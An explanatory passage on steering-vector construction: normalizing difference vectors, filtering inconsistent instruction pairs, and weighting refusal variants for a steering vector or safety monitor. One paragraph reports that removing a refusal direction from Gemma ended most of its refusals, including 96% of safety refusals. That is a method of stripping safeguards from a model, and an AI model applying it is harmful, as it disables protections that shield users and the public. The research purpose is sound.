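GRACE sometimes scales every difference vector to length 1 before averaging, so that a few very long ones don't dominate the average. In Gemma 3, this improved steering for 12 of the 20 concepts and never lowered the score by more than 1 point. The largest gain, 6.54 points, was for the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few differences were about ten times as long as the others. In the other two models, uneven lengths didn't predict whether normalizing would help.

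Normalizing the differences makes sense if their length is irrelevant. If the breakfast differences are longer than the bomb differences, their length partly makes up for their small share of the examples, and normalizing removes that effect. If they are shorter, normalizing increases their influence on the extracted direction.

### Bad examples or a rare form?

GRACE can also drop instruction pairs whose directions differ too much from the others. At each layer, it computes a mean direction for each of the five pairs and keeps the largest group in which any two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. For hallucination in the small Gemma 2 model, this filter removed the same two pairs at nearly every layer where it removed any, and it raised the best steering score by 3.19 points.

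In Gemma 3, the same rule removed a different two pairs for the same concept. At the same layers and strengths, removing them made steering worse by 1.34 points on average, compared with a gain of 0.76 in the small model. Robertson and colleagues conclude that the pairs removed from the larger model's data had contributed useful diversity. The loss was not uniform, since the best single setting they found for hallucination in Gemma 3 used the reduced set.

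The cosines did not predict whether a smaller set would do better or worse. GRACE therefore runs ten trial comparisons before accepting a smaller set, and it accepted only 6 of 60. In a separate test on eight concepts, dropping the most inconsistent instruction pair lowered the score by an average of 0.7 points.

The 0.7 rule might well delete the breakfast questions from the researcher's refusals. Some kinds of refusal have a true cosine below 0.7, and with only ten pairs, noise can push the measured cosine far below the true one. Ten mislabeled examples could produce a similarly low cosine. Lee and Valiant's robust mean has this problem too, and covariance projection doesn't correct the mix at all.

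More data can distinguish a stable pattern from noise, because the direction for a real variant of the behavior will also work on new examples of that variant. But a systematic labeling mistake also produces a stable pattern, so someone has to read the examples and decide whether a response like "I can't know what you had for breakfast" counts as the behavior.

Trial runs still require that decision. If 90% of the test questions are dangerous requests, a vector without the breakfast refusals will probably score slightly better, so dropping them will look like an improvement. Scoring each variant separately would show the loss.

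### Which mix is right?

The mix of a contrast set often reflects which examples were easy to find, and that mix isn't necessarily the best one for the vector. Im and Li's result about squared distance suggests a way to choose. If errors on variant k have weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1, then Σ wₖdₖ minimizes the weighted squared distance to the variant directions dₖ. Choosing a mix therefore means deciding how much an error on each variant matters.

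Suppose that in actual use, 2% of the requests that call for a refusal are dangerous and 98% are unanswerable, but an error on a dangerous request does 200 times as much harm. Weighting by frequency gives a dangerous-to-unanswerable mix of 2/98. Weighting by frequency times harm gives 0.02 × 200 = 4 against 0.98, or about 80/20. The table shows the resulting vectors for variant directions with a cosine of 0.75, without noise.

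| Weighting | Dangerous / unanswerable | Cosine with dangerous | Cosine with unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency in use | 2/98 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Equal | 50/50 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Frequency times harm | 80/20 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| As collected | 90/10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Weighting variants by frequency suits a steering vector that should work well for the average user. Weighting them by harm is better for a safety monitor, where missing one bomb request may matter more than missing many cases of a model inventing a breakfast. Equal weights make sense when nobody knows how often each variant will occur, because with two variants whose vectors have equal length, they make the worse of the two results as good as possible.

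Whether a mix is equal also depends on how finely someone divides the behavior. Seven of the 11 refusal groups of Joad and colleagues concern safety, so equal weight per group gives safety 64% of the total, while equal weight for the two families, safety and non-safety, gives it 50%. The same choice affects test scores. In Gemma, removing the direction from the single dataset ended 75.8% of all refusals in the test. The figure was 60.4% when the researchers counted the two families equally, because the removal ended 96% of the safety refusals and 25% of the others.

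The most useful next step for the 90/10 set is to collect more breakfast questions. With 90 pairs of each kind, the researcher can compute the vector for any of these weightings from the same data and change the weights if the purpose changes.
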